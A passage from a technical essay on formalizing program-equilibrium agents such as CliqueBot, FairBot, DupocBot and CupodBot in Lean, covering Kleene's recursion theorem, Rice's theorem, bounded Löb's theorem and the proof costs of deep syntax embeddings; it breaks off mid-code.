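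c(x) = d(⟨d, x⟩) = f(`d.curry d`, x) = f(c, x).

The first step uses the equation for `curry`, the second the definition of d, and the third the definition of c. The program c contains the code of d, which is smaller than the code of c, and computes its own code from that of d. According to Moschovakis, when some of Kleene's students asked him how he had found the proof, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he "fiddled around" with the s-m-n property.

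Mathlib takes a slightly longer route, first proving Rogers's fixed-point theorem, `fixed_point`, which states that every computable function from programs to programs maps some program to one that behaves the same way. Applying this theorem to the function that maps c to `p.curry c`, where p is a program for f, gives Kleene's theorem.

### CliqueBot in Lean

CliqueBot's specification is to output 1 if the input is CliqueBot's own code, and 0 otherwise. With Mathlib imported, the construction takes about twenty lines:

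```lean
open Nat.Partrec (Code)

def sameCode (c : Code) (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n = Encodable.encode c then 1 else 0

theorem sameCode_computable : Computable₂ sameCode := by
  have h : Primrec fun p : Code × Nat =>
      (if p.2 = Encodable.encode p.1 then 1 else 0 : Nat) :=
    Primrec.ite
      (Primrec.eq.comp Primrec.snd (Primrec.encode.comp Primrec.fst))
      (Primrec.const 1) (Primrec.const 0)
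  exact h.to_comp

theorem cliqueBot_exists :
    ∃ c : Code, ∀ n, c.eval n = Part.some (sameCode c n) := by
  obtain ⟨c, hc⟩ := Code.fixed_point₂
    (f := fun c n => Part.some (sameCode c n)) sameCode_computable
  exact ⟨c, fun n => congrFun hc n⟩
```

The middle theorem, which proves that the test is computable, takes the most work. Its proof follows the structure of the definition. Taking either component of a pair, converting a program to its code, and comparing two numbers are all primitive recursive, as are the constants 1 and 0. `Primrec.ite` combines these facts to show that the whole test is primitive recursive, and `to_comp` derives computability from that, since every primitive recursive function is computable. Carneiro reports a similar experience with his proof of Rogers's theorem, where the hardest part was showing that two auxiliary functions are partial recursive, and one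 tactic proved the chain of equations.

The program `c` from the last theorem cooperates with itself and defects against every other program, because different programs have different codes. The equilibrium argument for CliqueBot, which *loebian cooperation version 2* also gives, considers only opponents that return C or D. In Mathlib an opponent may also run forever, so stating the equilibrium as a theorem first requires defining the payoffs for such a match.

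The program `c.comp Code.id` passes its input unchanged to CliqueBot, whose code is `c`, so it has the same behaviour as CliqueBot but a different code. Both cooperate only with `c`. When they play each other, `c.comp Code.id` therefore cooperates and gets −1, while CliqueBot defects and gets 3. Two copies of `c.comp Code.id` defect against each other because their code is not `c`.

Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* studies such victims and ways of enlarging the clique. Any computable relation K between programs can replace equality, and Kleene's theorem then provides a program x that cooperates with y exactly when K(x, y) holds. For example, K could hold when two programs are equal after all outer layers of the form `comp · Code.id` are removed. The original and its infinitely many padded copies would then all cooperate with one another.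 Nakayama proved that such a clique always leaves out some program with the same behaviour, which cooperates with the members while they defect against it.

### What the recursion theorem leaves open

The equation `c.eval = f c` constrains only the behaviour of `c`, not its length or running time. The program that Mathlib's proof provides as CliqueBot is far too long to write out, although a short CliqueBot is easy to write in an ordinary programming language. The length comes from `curry`, which stores a number n as the program for the constant n, built by applying `succ` n times to `zero`. The fixed point stores the code of another program in this way, and codes grow quickly because wrapping a program in `pair`, `comp` or `prec` at least squares its code. The constants 1, 2 and 3 already have the codes 14, 794 and 2,521,754.

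The theorem doesn't identify a unique program either. Nakayama notes that f has infinitely many fixed points if it always returns a value, so there are infinitely many CliqueBots. A theorem that two CliqueBots cooperate therefore has to use the same `c` for both.

Even the behaviour may be undetermined. Take the specification of Mirror:

```lean
def IsMirror (m : Code) : Prop :=
  ∀ d : Code, m.eval (Encodable.encode d) = d.eval (Encodable.encode m)
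```

So `m` does against `d` whatever `d` does against `m`. Kleene's theorem provides such a program, since `eval` is partial recursive. If `d` is `m` itself, both sides of the equation are the same, so the specification allows any result. The theorem also provides a player that cooperates if the opponent's code is its own and otherwise runs the opponent. This player satisfies `IsMirror` too, as do versions that defect or run forever against themselves.

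The modified player needs an if-then-else with a branch that may not halt. Carneiro found this surprisingly difficult. The usual construction by primitive recursion computes one branch on the way to the other, so the program runs forever if that branch does, even when its result isn't needed. The solution is to choose between the codes of the two branches, which are only numbers, and then evaluate the chosen code. The lemma `Partrec.cond`, listed in FormalizedFormalLogic's *Computability theory and the halting problem*, provides this construction for agents.

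### Rice's theorem and the limits of reading code

CliqueBot's test is easy because it compares texts. Usually, though, a player would like to know what its opponent will do. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for finding out. The same module states it for a set `C` of programs:

```lean
theorem rice₂ (C : Set Code)
    (H : ∀ cf cg : Code, cf.eval = cg.eval → (cf ∈ C ↔ cg ∈ C)) :
    (ComputablePred fun c => c ∈ C) ↔ C = ∅ ∨ C = Set.univ
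```

The hypothesis `H` is that membership in `C` depends only on a program's behaviour. The conclusion is that a program can decide membership only if `C` is empty or contains every program.

Carneiro's proof uses Kleene's theorem. Suppose program J decides membership in C, program p is in C, and program q isn't. Let c be a program that runs J on its own code, then behaves like q if J returns yes and like p if J returns no. If J returns yes on c, then c is outside C because it behaves like q. If J returns no, then c is in C because it behaves like p, so J is wrong in both cases.

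It follows that no program always returns a move and cooperates with exactly those opponents that cooperate with it. Suppose a program *a* did this. The set of programs that cooperate with *a* depends only on the programs' behaviour, contains program 14 and doesn't contain program 0. Running *a* would decide membership in this set, which contradicts Rice's theorem. A player can still recognize some of the programs that cooperate with it, as CliqueBot does, but it has to miss others or sometimes fail to return a move.

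### Opponents that always halt

Rice's theorem depends on opponents that may run forever. If all opponents are total (they halt on every input), a player can learn something about their behaviour by running them. The counterpart here of `tester` from the hierarchy of levels runs its opponent against programs 14 and 0 and cooperates if the results are C and D.

If a player returns a move against every total program and treats total programs with equal outputs alike, a machine that can only request the opponent's outputs, without seeing its code, can make all the same decisions against total opponents. This follows from the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield theorem, which Ceitin proved independently in a more general form. In Moschovakis's version, one can compute, from the code of any total opponent f, a number s such that the player makes the same move against every total program that agrees with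 f on the inputs below s.

Suppose that the player M cooperates with f. The proof uses Kleene's theorem to construct a program z that can refer to its own code. On input u, z first runs M on that code for u steps. If M has not cooperated by then, z returns f(u). If M has cooperated, z searches for a function h that matches every output z gave before that point, is 0 from some input onwards, and makes M defect. From then on, z returns the values of h.

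M must cooperate with z at some step, because otherwise z would copy f forever and M would have to treat it like f. If the search finds a function h, then z is total and has the same outputs as h, so M would have to defect against z, but it has already cooperated. So no such h exists, and M cooperates with every function that is eventually 0 and agrees with f up to that point. A similar argument extends the result to all total programs.

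For players that meet its conditions, the theorem rules out even quite simple aims, such as cooperating with exactly the unconditional cooperators. Such a player's decision about program 14 depends on that program's moves against only finitely many opponents, so the player also cooperates with a program that cooperates against all of those opponents and defects against everyone else. The limit doesn't apply to `behavesLike`, which is noncomputable, or to CliqueBot, which can treat two programs differently even when their outputs are equal.

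### The information in a program

The result changes if the player may run forever instead of defecting. Such a player only has to confirm that an opponent has some property, and never has to reject one. Hoyrup and Rojas (2017), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, summarize the classical results, which compare having an opponent's code with having only its outputs:

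| Opponents | Deciding a property of behaviour | Confirming a property of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| May run forever | Code adds nothing (Rice) | Code adds nothing (Rice–Shapiro) |
| Always halt | Code adds nothing (Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield) | Code can help (Friedberg) |

For the last case, Hoyrup and Rojas (2015) proved that a player can confirm a property of total functions from a program exactly when it can do so from the function's outputs and any upper bound on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The length of the given program is such a bound, so a player that treats programs with equal outputs alike gains nothing from the code beyond the outputs and this bound.

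Hoyrup's slides of the same title give an example based on Friedberg's. A number n is compressible if some program shorter than log₂ n prints it. Infinitely many numbers are incompressible. In terms of agents, the example is the set of opponents that always defect, together with those whose first cooperation, in numerical order, is with a program whose code is compressible.

Given only an opponent's outputs, a player can't confirm this property for an opponent that always defects, because after any finite number of defections, the first cooperation might still come at an incompressible code. Given the opponent's program, of length ℓ, the player can check all inputs up to 2^(ℓ+k), where k is a suitable constant. If it finds a cooperation at some n, it searches for a short program that prints n. If it finds no cooperation, the first one, if it exists, comes at some n above 2^(ℓ+k). A program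 of length at most ℓ + k can print this n by running the opponent until it cooperates, so n is compressible, since ℓ + k is less than log₂ n. The player can cooperate if it finds a short program in the first case, or if it finds no cooperation, because the opponent then has the property.

An upper bound on a program's length gives much less information than the program itself. Hoyrup and Rojas proved that no method can generally recover a program for an infinite sequence from its terms and such a bound, even when given two candidate programs, one of which is correct. Consider the sequence that is zero until program i halts and one afterwards. If program i never halts, a recovery method would have to announce a program for the constant zero after reading finitely many zeros. Program i would then have to halt within that many steps or not at all, which would solve the halting problem. They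 also found an exception to their main result, a case where programs for partial functions provide further usable information, but the output in that case is an infinite object, unlike a move in a game.

### What Mathlib's codes lack for agents

Mathlib's codes suit theorems in which a deterministic player reads a natural number and returns one. Other observations must be encoded as natural numbers, and Mathlib provides encodings for pairs, lists and many other countable types. An agent that observes an arbitrary real number or Lean function has no code of this kind.

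The language has no random choice, so it can't express Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot directly. An author can add a random number to the input and define probabilities outside the language, using Mathlib's probability theory. Programs also can't interact during a run, so in a repeated game the program has to start again each round with the whole history as its input.

A world program can take the agent's code as input. If the program already contains that code, surgery is awkward because `Code` has no constructor for marking a call, and a world that runs the agent through a universal program may store the agent's code as a long chain of successors, like any other constant.

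The most serious gap is that Mathlib does not define a step count for running these codes. An author can define a second evaluator that counts steps, but `fixed_point₂` gives no bound on that count, so theorems about players with limited time need a new proof of the recursion theorem that includes a bound. Players that search for proofs up to a certain length also need a measure of proof length. Duclaux and colleagues define one, along with their own program codes and evaluator.

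## Agents that search for proofs about each other's code

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting opponents from their code, but a player can still search for a proof about a particular opponent and act on the result. The best-known such player is FairBot. As Barasz and colleagues define it, FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. Assuming that Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

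FairBot needs syntax because it tries to prove a sentence about two programs, and that sentence must contain both. A sentence of arithmetic can contain a program's Gödel code, but not a Lean function. FairBot also has to refer to its own code. The diagonal lemma makes such self-reference possible for sentences of arithmetic, as Kleene's theorem does for programs.

FairBot's search has no limit, so as a program it might never stop. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a player that always stops, called DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches the proofs of at most k characters for one that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects if there is none. Duclaux and colleagues call this player DupocBot. Against an unconditional cooperator, DupocBot cooperates if k is large enough for the short proof that this opponent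 cooperates, and defects otherwise.

### Why DupocBot cooperates with itself

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other once k is large enough. Each copy searches for a proof that the other cooperates. Such a proof seems to require a proof about a proof, and so on without end, so one might expect both searches to fail and both copies to defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% predicted defection.

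The reason is Löb's theorem, from 1955. Let □p be the sentence of arithmetic stating that p has a proof. Löb's theorem says that if a system such as Peano Arithmetic proves □p → p, then it also proves p. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → p, or "if this sentence is provable, then p".

1. If ψ has a proof, then □ψ → p has one too. The system can also check the proof of ψ, which proves □ψ. Combining the two gives a proof of p. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □p.
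2. By assumption, the system proves □p → p, so it proves □ψ → p.
3. This last sentence is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ. It can therefore prove □ψ, and p follows.

Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". A proof of p makes FairBot cooperate, so □p → p follows from FairBot's definition. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves p, and FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots with different source code also cooperate. Let A be the sentence that the first cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then each part is provable, so both are true by these implications. "A and B" then follows by Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two players can use different programming languages or different formal systems, within limits.

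Mirror's specification allowed any result when Mirror played itself, but FairBot's determines the result in the same situation, because FairBot acts on what is provable about the opponent's move and not on the move itself.

For DupocBot, the proof also has to fit into k characters. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that takes length into account. Let □ₙp state that p has a proof of at most n characters, let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If the system proves

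for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold beyond which the system proves p(k) for every k. "Fast enough" means faster than log k, if the system can verify its own proofs at a cost proportional to their length. For DupocBot, f(k) is k and p(k) is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself". A proof of p(k) with at most k characters makes the player cooperate, so the assumption holds.

The budget is large enough because one proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds only the characters needed to write k, about log k in binary. The total proof length therefore grows like log k, while the budget grows like k. The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold.

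Trying every string in alphabetical order would take exponential time, but the result doesn't depend on the search order. Critch and colleagues note that two players that start with the right proof would cooperate almost immediately.

They also define CUPOD(k), or CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which searches for a proof that the opponent defects, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. The same argument, with defection in place of cooperation, proves that two CupodBots defect against each other for large k, even though CupodBot looks like the friendlier of the two agents because it cooperates when it finds no proof.

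### Bots as typed syntax trees in Agda

*Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) formalizes this kind of player in Agda without Gödel numbers. The paper represents a small type theory with datatypes for the theory's types and terms. The Agda type of a term's syntax tree records the term's type, so only well-typed terms have trees. In Agda, as in Lean, propositions are types, so "X is provable" becomes the type of syntax trees for terms of type X, and a proof that X is provable is such a tree.

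An interpretation function maps the types of the small language to Agda types, and its terms to elements of those types. It serves as the evaluator and also proves that the language is consistent, because a term of the language's empty type would give an element of Agda's empty type, which has none.

The type of bots has to satisfy the equation

Bot ≅ Term Bot → Term Bot → Type.

A bot takes its own source code and its opponent's and returns a proposition that is true exactly when the bot cooperates. The equation that defines the type of bots resembles the structure `Agent` that Lean rejected, except that a bot takes an agent's code as input and `Agent` took an agent. Gross and colleagues solved the equation by adding a constructor called `Quine` to the language. The type `Quine φ` is equivalent to φ applied to the code of `Quine φ`, so the type of bots is a quine.

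FairBot returns the proposition that "the opponent cooperates with me" has a proof. It builds this proposition by turning the opponent's code into the code of the quoted claim and stating that the claim has a proof. The language has no operation that turns the code of a claim back into the claim. If it had one, a bot could return the negation of what it returns against itself, as `contrary` did. The Agda code proves that a smaller version of the language contains no general interpreter. Such an interpreter would turn a proof of a contradiction into a contradiction, which by Löb's theorem would make the language inconsistent.

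Agda checks that DefectBot cooperates with nobody and that CooperateBot cooperates with everybody. Gross and colleagues left the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself as an exercise for this general type of bots. They proved it in an appendix, in a simpler language that has Löb's theorem as a built-in rule but no general type of bots. For arbitrary propositions A and B, the theorem there derives both A and B from □A → B and □B → A. This is the core of the argument about two FairBots, but the bots do not appear in the theorem.

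None of these bots can be run to get a move, since each returns a proposition. An executable version would need something like DupocBot's limited search.

### The Lean formalizations of 2026

Barasz and colleagues developed a theory of modal agents, a class that includes FairBot. A modal agent's action is determined by a logical formula about what can be proved about how the opponent acts against the agent itself and against certain simpler modal agents. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but, unlike FairBot, defects against CooperateBot.

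Berns formalized modal agents in the Lean library ModalAgents. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the library uses unlimited provability, so it has neither proof lengths nor an evaluator.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a Lean library of nine programs with limited proof search. The library contains 45 theorems, one for the outcome of each pairing of programs, including each program against itself. People wrote the original proofs, and an automated pipeline later reproved 40 of the theorems.

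The formalization by Duclaux and colleagues, from November 2026, also proves the results about provability that DupocBot's cooperation depends on. It has a datatype `Prog` of programs and a datatype `Formula` of the claims they search for. Here is a cut-down version of the two:

```lean
mutual
inductive Player where
  | const  : Action → Player
  | self   : Player
  | opp    : Player
  | search : Nat → Claim → Player → Player → Player

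inductive Claim where
  | plays : Player → Player → Action → Claim
  | eq    : Player → Player → Claim
  | imp   : Claim → Claim → Claim
  | neg   : Claim → Claim
  | box   : Nat → Claim → Claim
end

def dupoc (k : Nat) : Player :=
  .search k (.plays .opp .self .C) (.const .C) (.const .D)

def cupod (k : Nat) : Player :=
  .search k (.plays .opp .self .D) (.const .D) (.const .C)
```

Players and claims can contain each other. The player `.search k φ p q` looks for a proof of `φ` with at most `k` symbols, then continues as `p` if one exists and as `q` otherwise. The names `self` and `opp` stand for the two players in the current match, so DupocBot can refer to itself without a quine. The claim `.plays p q a` states that `p` plays `a` against `q`, and `.box k φ` states that `φ` has a proof with at most `k` symbols.

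The claim `.eq p q` states that `p` and `q` are literally the same program. CupodTrollBot uses such a claim to choose its move, defecting if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperating otherwise. The no-inspection lemma rules out such a test when opponents are native functions.

The full type `Prog` has ten constructors. Seven are for ordinary players, including `sim`, which runs one program against another, and a program can branch on the resulting action. The remaining three constructors are for players that have only partial information about their opponent. `tvote` takes a weighted vote over the programs the opponent might be, while `sys` and `selfIdx` let several such players refer to one another.

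The evaluator is a relation, `EvalGraph n me opp p a`, which holds when the program `p` plays `a` with fuel `n` in the match of `me` against `opp`. Fuel limits nested simulation, and a separate number, `k`, limits the length of proofs. The evaluator's clause for `search` depends only on whether a proof within that limit exists. A computer could in principle check every candidate proof, but there are far too many, so Duclaux and colleagues established the outcomes by proving theorems about the players instead of running them.

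### Arithmetic inside Lean

These players search for derivations in a formal system S, not for Lean proofs. S is represented by syntax in Lean and consists of Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, for the two actions. An axiom states that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Duclaux and colleagues use Lean to prove theorems about S and the players.

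The Gödel codes of programs are built from pairs, and the code of a pair ⟨x, y⟩ is (x + y)² + y. Unlike Mathlib's pairing, this leaves some numbers unused, such as 3. A search program has the code

⟨6, ⟨k, ⟨code of φ, ⟨code of p, code of q⟩⟩⟩⟩ + 1.

DupocBot(k) searches for a proof of a sentence about DupocBot(k), so the sentence must contain k. A proof in S is at least as long as the sentence it proves. If k were written as a chain of k successors, as constants are in Mathlib's programs, the sentence would exceed the limit on proof length and the search could never succeed. Duclaux and colleagues write k in binary, which takes about log k symbols.

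The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, counted over all its steps. Only finitely many proofs have length at most k, and their codes all lie below some bound B(k). Bounded provability is therefore a formula of arithmetic:

□ₖφ means that some d < B(k) codes a proof of φ of length at most k.

Lean proves that this formula is true exactly when φ has such a proof. There are three situations to distinguish: S has no proof of φ within k symbols, S has a proof of "not φ" within k symbols, and S proves that φ has no proof within k symbols. Since S proves only true statements, the second and third each imply the first, but the first does not guarantee a short proof of "not φ" or of the statement that φ has no proof within k symbols.

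Löb's argument also requires S to verify its own proofs. If φ has a proof of length n, S must be able to prove that it does without using too many symbols. Critch and colleagues assumed that the number of symbols needed is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean that it is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This much weaker bound suffices because the argument applies it only to short proofs, whose length grows like a power of log k. The Lean theorem that DupocBot cooperates with itself therefore has no unproved assumptions about S.

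The formalization also corrected a published example. Critch and colleagues defined DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects". The answer they gave to an easy exercise was that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. In fact, DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough. If it had a short proof that it defects, it could also prove the implication, because the premise "I cooperate" would be false, and it would then defect. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, it therefore does defect.

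### Swapping cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues left the match between DupocBot and CupodBot open, but conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They pointed out that a symmetry argument does not prove this, because exchanging C and D in the players does not exchange them inside the proof checker. The argument is that the two programs are mirror images and so should take opposite actions, which leaves only (D, C) because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

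Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing S so that the exchange works there too. They call the exchange transposition. For the cut-down language it looks like this:

```lean
mutual
def Player.transpose : Player → Player
  | .const a        => .const (opposite a)
  | .self           => .self
  | .opp            => .opp
  | .search k φ p q => .search k φ.transpose p.transpose q.transpose

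def Claim.transpose : Claim → Claim
  | .plays p q a => .plays p.transpose q.transpose (opposite a)
  | .eq p q      => .eq p.transpose q.transpose
  | .imp φ ψ     => .imp φ.transpose ψ.transpose
  | .neg φ       => .neg φ.transpose
  | .box k φ     => .box k φ.transpose
end

example (k : Nat) : (dupoc k).transpose = cupod k := by
  simp [dupoc, cupod, Player.transpose, Claim.transpose, opposite]
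```

The function changes both the actions a program plays and the actions in the claims it tries to prove. It turns DupocBot into CupodBot.

Swapping c_C and c_D throughout a proof in S produces a proof of the transposed sentence with exactly the same length. Logical steps remain valid because they don't depend on which constants occur, and the axioms of Peano Arithmetic contain neither constant. The axiom about the two constants becomes a reordered version of itself, which Duclaux and colleagues also included as an axiom. A sentence therefore has a proof within k symbols exactly when its transpose does.

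Duclaux and colleagues name a program by an expression that computes its code, so that swapping the constants c_C and c_D turns a name for DupocBot into a name for CupodBot. The expression starts from the program's code or that of its transpose, whichever is smaller, and fills in the actions using c_C and c_D. If a sentence contained DupocBot's code as an ordinary numeral, the swap would leave the numeral unchanged, and the sentence would still be about DupocBot.

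It follows that transposing both players in a match transposes both actions. A search in the original match succeeds exactly when the corresponding search in the transposed match does, so the programs take corresponding branches. Suppose DupocBot plays a against CupodBot, and CupodBot plays b. Transposing both players gives the same match with the roles reversed, so b must be the opposite of a. This leaves (C, D) and (D, C). DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, which rules out (C, D), so the outcome is (D, C).

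The outcome is (D, C) for every k. For very small k this is obvious, because neither player finds a proof and each takes its default action. The result is more surprising for large k, because DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects, and both claims are true. However large k is, neither claim has a proof within k symbols.

The theorem covers only S, but Critch and colleagues asked about a general class of proof systems. The proof relies on an exact symmetry that a system lacks if its axioms fix C as 0 and D as 1.

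### What a shallow embedding could have stated

If both players were native functions, Lean could state only the end of this argument:

```lean
theorem last_step (a b : Action) (h : b = opposite a)
    (safe : ¬ (a = .C ∧ b = .D)) : a = .D ∧ b = .C := by
  cases a <;> simp_all [opposite]
```

The hypothesis `h` contains everything the symmetry argument contributes. The proof of `h` exchanges C and D in a program, in the claims the program searches for, and in the proofs of those claims, but a native function gives no access to any of these.

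One might try to keep the players as functions and add provability as an operation on Lean's propositions. The operation would have to satisfy Löb's theorem, and `True` would have to be provable. These two requirements already make it useless:

```lean
theorem everything_provable (Prov : Prop → Prop) (nec : Prov True)
    (loeb : ∀ p, Prov (Prov p → p) → Prov p) (p : Prop) : Prov p := by
  by_cases h : Prov p
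  · exact h
  · exact loeb p (by simpa [h] using nec)
```

Suppose that `p` were not provable. Then `Prov p → p` would be true, because its premise is false. Lean's axiom of propositional extensionality makes any two true propositions equal, so the implication would equal `True` and therefore be provable. Löb's theorem would then make `p` provable, contradicting the assumption. With such an operation, every proposition would therefore be provable, and a FairBot would find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates. Provability has to distinguish between sentences with the same truth value, just as CliqueBot has to distinguish between programs with the same behaviour.

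A shallow version does exist for modal agents. It replaces each proposition by a function from levels to propositions, and treats a claim as provable at level n if it holds at every lower level:

```lean
def Box (p : Nat → Prop) (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ m, m < n → p m

theorem loeb (p : Nat → Prop) (h : ∀ n, Box p n → p n) (n : Nat) :
    p n := Nat.strongRecOn n h
```

In this model, Löb's theorem is ordinary induction on levels. If FairBot's cooperation with itself holds at a level whenever it holds at all lower levels, it holds at every level. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where every claim counts as provable, and defects at all higher levels. The actual outcome is the behaviour at high levels, so FairBot defects. Barasz and colleagues used models of this kind to compute how modal agents play against one another.

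This works because modal agents, like native functions, ignore how their opponents' code is written. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if Peano Arithmetic proves that they always act alike. But the levels cannot express DupocBot's k-symbol limit on proof length, or CupodTrollBot's check for whether its opponent's code matches one particular text. The theorem that links the levels to provability in Peano Arithmetic is also about syntax.

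### The outcomes and the nine undecided pairs

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairs if each program also plays itself. They decided 69 of the pairs. Here are some results for DupocBot, with its own action first:

| Opponent | Outcome | Holds for | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | D, D | every k | S proves only true statements |
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | large k | a short proof of cooperation exists |
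| **DupocBot** | C, C | large k | bounded form of Löb's theorem |
| **CupodBot** | D, C | every k | transposition |
| **CupodTrollBot** | D, C or C, C | large k | undecided |

In the last match, CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. No such proof exists, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because a search through all proofs of length k fails, and DupocBot would have to prove within k symbols that this search fails.

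Such a proof may not fit within the limit of k symbols. AntiBot, for example, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, so S would have proved something false. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure and the resulting action within k symbols, AntiBot would have found a proof that it defects. So for at least some failed searches, any proof of the failure and the resulting action is longer than k symbols.

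The nine undecided pairs depend on the length of consistency proofs. S could prove any sentence from a contradiction in a few more lines, so a proof that some sentence has no proof of length k also yields a proof that S has no contradiction of length slightly below k. For each fixed n, S can prove that it has no contradiction of length at most n, since this is a finite check. Friedman and Pudlák showed that this proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is open whether about n symbols are enough.

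If DupocBot finds its proof about CupodTrollBot within k symbols, S can prove its own consistency up to length k − O(log k) in about k symbols. Showing that DupocBot succeeds would therefore answer the open question. In the Lean theorem, the outcome for large k is (C, C) if the proof fits within k symbols and (D, C) if it doesn't. All nine undecided pairs involve either DupocBot or CIMCIC, a similar player that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates".

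If proofs can be of any length, an agent can avoid this problem by moving to a stronger system. PrudentBot does this by assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues also defined a PrudentBot that limits both of its searches to k symbols. Two copies of it cooperate if the required proof that a search failed fits within that limit, and defect otherwise.

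Duclaux and colleagues analyzed the game assuming that such proofs don't fit, then repeated the calculations with the opposite assumption. They used eight of the programs, and two pairs of these are undecided. The equilibria fall into three connected groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 and 0, respectively. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them.

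They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

In a further experiment, each program received only a probability distribution over possible opponents. It cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a total probability of at least α. With α = 0.8 and signals based on the opponents' behaviour, full cooperation first became an equilibrium when the signals removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At that level and above, every simulated population reached full cooperation. With signals based on comparisons of the programs' syntax trees, this equilibrium first appeared at 57%.

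## What syntax costs in proof effort

The theorem `defect_dominant`, about players written as native functions, has a one-line proof. The formalization in which Duclaux and colleagues proved that two copies of DupocBot cooperate has about 159,000 lines of Lean. Some of the difference arises because cooperation by proof search is a harder subject than dominance. Zhang's convergence theorems took about 10,000 lines even though their agents are native functions. But a deep embedding also requires several kinds of work that a shallow one doesn't.

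### Variable binding and substitution

Languages with quantifiers or local definitions have bound variables, so replacing one variable by another can give the wrong result. For example, if we simply replace x by y in "some player y differs from x", the quantifier captures the new y, and we get "some player y differs from y", which is false.

One remedy is to replace variable names with numbers. A de Bruijn index is the number of quantifiers between a variable and the quantifier that binds it, so 0 refers to the nearest quantifier. An index greater than or equal to the number of enclosing quantifiers refers to a free variable.

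```lean
inductive Fml where
  | differ : Nat → Nat → Fml   -- two players differ
  | ex     : Fml → Fml         -- for some player, ...
```

def under (f : Nat → Nat) : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => f n + 1

def rename (f : Nat → Nat) : Fml → Fml
  | .differ a b => .differ (f a) (f b)
  | .ex p       => .ex (rename (under f) p)

example : rename (fun _ => 1) (.ex (.differ 0 1))
    = .ex (.differ 0 2) := rfl
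```

Let x be free variable 0 and y free variable 1. Inside the quantifier both numbers go up by one, so `rename` has to adjust `f` with `under`. The example replaces x with y and correctly gives "some player differs from y".

Proofs about such a language constantly need facts that a mathematician would use without comment, for example that two renamings in a row amount to a single one:

```lean
theorem under_comp (f g : Nat → Nat) :
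    under (f ∘ g) = under f ∘ under g := by
  funext n
  cases n <;> rfl

theorem rename_comp (f g : Nat → Nat) (p : Fml) :
    rename f (rename g p) = rename (f ∘ g) p := by
  induction p generalizing f g with
  | differ a b => rfl
  | ex p ih => simp [rename, ih, under_comp]
```

If variables can also stand for compound terms, substitution needs its own versions of these lemmas.

The proof effort depends heavily on how syntax is represented. In his Coq proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, Russell O'Connor had to combine three lemmas about substitution in one induction of 1,900 lines, and he blamed the step that renames bound variables. Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, proved one of the three in two steps. Isabelle's nominal package treats formulas as equal if they differ only in the names of their bound variables.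 Because it does this with a quotient, no function can return the name of a bound variable, just as no Lean function can return the text of another function. Most recursive definitions also need a small proof that they use names legitimately.

The Lean library Foundation, on which Duclaux and colleagues built, mixes the two styles by using numbers for bound variables and a separate type for free ones, as Saitou and Noguchi (2026) describe in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. A formula's type also records how many bound variables still lack a quantifier. A sentence has none, so Lean reports a type error if a supposed sentence contains one.

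### Encoding and decoding

A player that reads numbers needs an encoding, a decoder and a proof that the decoder recovers the original. For moves this is trivial:

```lean
def moveCode : Action → Nat
  | .C => 1
  | .D => 0

def decodeMove : Nat → Option Action
  | 0 => some .D
  | 1 => some .C
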